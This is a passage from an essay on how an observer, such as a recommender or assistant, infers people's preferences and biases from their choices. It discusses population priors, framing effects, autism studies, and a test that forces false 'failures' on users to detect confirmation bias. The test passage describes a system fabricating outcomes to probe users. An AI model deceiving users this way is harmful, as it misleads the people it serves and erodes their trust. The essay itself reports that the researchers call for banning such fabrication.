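where m is how often she expects the option to succeed, C is a constant and p is greater than 1. As she grows more confident, she becomes much less likely to notice evidence against her. She can get stuck. Of 4,000 simulated users who began by favouring an option that worked half the time, 1,824 were trapped on it by the end of 1,000 rounds, although another option worked 80 percent of the time.

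The repeated failures described earlier can expose this bias. In one simulation, the user initially expects her favourite option to succeed 83 percent of the time. After 16 failures, an unbiased user expects 23 percent and usually switches to another option. A biased user who has perceived all 16 as successes expects 95 percent and keeps choosing the same one. Sixteen rounds were enough to tell the two apart fairly reliably, although the theory guarantees this only with 260.

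The guarantee holds only if the biased user is already confident enough and her bias is strong near certainty. The bias in that simulation was extreme, since a user who expected success 83 percent of the time would notice a failure about once in 3,600 times. The test also detected considerably weaker biases, but it had not detected the weakest after 600 rounds.

The two candidate users must also hold equally firm beliefs when the test begins. Someone who has seen her favourite option succeed 500 times in 600 tries also expects it to succeed 83 percent of the time. After 16 failures she would still expect 81 percent, and she would be right to stay with it. An observer who didn't know about her experience would mistake her choice for a bias.

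Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching a user without intervening could reveal confirmation bias, and which interventions reveal a fixed bias. Forced failures should reveal something about a fixed bias if the user sometimes mistakes a failure for a success, but the theory doesn't establish how much. All the users in these tests were simulated, so the results can't show how often real people make either kind of error.

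### The worst-case objection

These cases suggest an objection to any population prior. A person may behave exactly as others do but for a rarer reason. If the prior makes her reason a thousand times less likely than the usual one, Bayes' rule keeps it a thousand times less likely however long an observer watches her, so he will be 99.9 percent sure of the wrong explanation.

The observer hasn't reasoned badly, and a more accurate prior wouldn't help the person he misreads, because the true explanation for her behavior is rare. If 100 million people behaved this way, he would misread about 100,000 of them, and none of them could correct him just by continuing to behave as usual.

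Christiano's version of the worst-case standard excludes people who could not exist given what is known about the world, so the troublesome cases could be set aside if psychology showed them to be impossible. The studies of autism and brain damage show only that some people lack common errors. They can't rule out someone with the opposite values and the opposite planner, because that person's choices would look normal. Evidence about how the brain produces choices might eventually rule out such a person, but more records of choices would not.

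### Widening the prior

The observer could give more weight to unusual ways of choosing. This clearly helps when his model has left out a common error. Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last day. An observer whose model allows only for random lapses is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task, while one whose model also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of that.

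Further widening has a drawback, mostly for typical people. Mia has the same taste for safe amounts as Leo, but the wording affects her in the usual way, so her log odds of taking the money under "keep £20" are 1.0 rather than 0.4. Suppose the observer knows these figures, has no prior opinion about either person's taste, and believes that the wording adds 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between people. He then widens the standard deviation to 0.6 to allow for people like Leo.

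| Observer's prior | Probability that Leo prefers the sure amount | Probability that Mia does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 16% | 98% |
| Standard deviation 0.6 | 37% | 75% |

Both of them do prefer it. The wider prior still leads to the wrong conclusion about Leo, though with less confidence, and it now leaves the preferences of Mia and everyone like her uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that under the widest prior, which gives every planner equal weight, behaviour is no evidence of anyone's values.

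A simpler remedy would be to use a separate prior for each known group, but some groups are too varied for this to help much. Shannon Cahalan and colleagues asked 255 autistic teenagers, 125 other teenagers and 228 adults to rate 120 foods and activities. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* that the autistic teenagers' tastes varied much more. Their average was therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and both adults and other autistic teenagers found them harder to predict. Autistic teenagers guessed non-autistic teenagers' tastes more accurately, even though they had knowledge of their own group to draw on.

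That study measured tastes rather than errors, but an observer also relies on a prior over tastes. Without one, a slightly wrong error model can lead the observer to infer absurd rewards, as happened with Erin's cafe. A person can therefore be atypical in what she wants, how she errs, or both.

### One mechanism with personal settings

Perhaps people share the same mechanisms of error and differ only in their settings. On this view, Leo has the same framing mechanism as everyone else, but its strength is zero, so he isn't an exception.

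If the observer can watch people under both descriptions, this solves the problem completely. Assume that "lose £30" lowers the log odds of taking the sure amount by as much as "keep £20" raises them:

| | "Keep £20" | "Lose £30" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mia | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The averages are equal, as they should be, and the observer has lost no precision about Mia. This is the most promising reply for the people psychologists have measured, because most of them make the same errors as other people, to a greater or lesser degree.

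Estimating each person's setting requires a lot of data about that person, under conditions that differ in the right way. Steinhardt and Evans point out that companies have many short records of different people but few long histories of any one person. The long histories leave out most of what happens offline. With little data on Leo, shrinkage would pull his setting towards Mia's.

The list of mechanisms may also be incomplete. The autistic participants who chose between flats were less sensitive to context, but they also searched differently when there was a lot to read, and a single setting for decoys would not capture that difference in search. A setting for how strongly Vera is tempted would not capture her distrust of devices either.

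A model can also include the right settings but provide no way to identify them. Biechy and colleagues' model allows u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the values for the user who gets most results backwards. But the observer can't distinguish her from an unbiased user by her choices, so it has to rely on the population prior, which will presumably favor the wrong interpretation.

### Asking and testing

The observer could ask people how they choose, which gave Taubinsky and Rees-Jones useful answers from shoppers, but people can misjudge how they reason. Bastan, Beck and Surtees, in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, found that autistic participants described themselves as less intuitive than others did, yet there was no meaningful difference in how the two groups reasoned on the tests. An observer who relied on these descriptions would have used different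 error models for people who performed alike. Vera's answer would also be ambiguous, because smokers learn to tell anyone who asks that they want to quit.

Testing people avoids some of this but burdens them. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, because people would lose trust or leave. In a gentler version, the observer intervenes only when the user picks her favourite option of her own accord. This version took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had 9.6 failures on average instead of 16.1.

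Typical people would bear most of that burden. If one user in 100 had the bias, the other 99 would go through about 950 failures in total so that the observer could find the one biased user. If the test wrongly flagged 5 percent of unbiased users, about five of every six people it flagged would not have the bias.

Biechy and colleagues also say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that safe evaluation requires consent, low stakes and counter-evidence people can verify. Under those rules, an assistant would have to show a user real evidence against her belief and see whether she changed her mind. That is much more acceptable than fabricating outcomes, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and she may have good reasons for keeping her belief.

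### Settling for most people

The remaining reply is to accept the average-case standard. On the invented figures, an observer who assumes every smoker wants to quit will be right about nine in ten of them before running any tests. That is probably good enough for a service that only decides which advertisements to show.

For anything more serious, the share of correct readings is the wrong thing to count. Suppose that blocking a smoker's card is worth 1 to someone who wants to quit and costs 5 to someone who doesn't. The average benefit is

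0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

so blocking every card helps on average. If the cost to a contented smoker is 10, the average becomes a loss of 0.1, although the observer is right about exactly the same people. Offering the card instead of imposing it would avoid most of the harm, and cautious action of this kind is open to an observer whichever of the four replies he prefers.

Even when the average is positive, the contented smoker loses every time, and with every service that uses the same prior.

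Meeting the standard also guarantees success only for the population that the prior describes. Exclusions in the autism studies, like the attention check in the 61-country survey, may have removed people who really do choose strangely. Shah, Catmur and Bird left out a non-autistic participant whose framing effect was more than three standard deviations above the group average. In their main study, Farmer and colleagues excluded 41 people from the comparison group and three autistic people for failing more than two questions in which one product was clearly the best.
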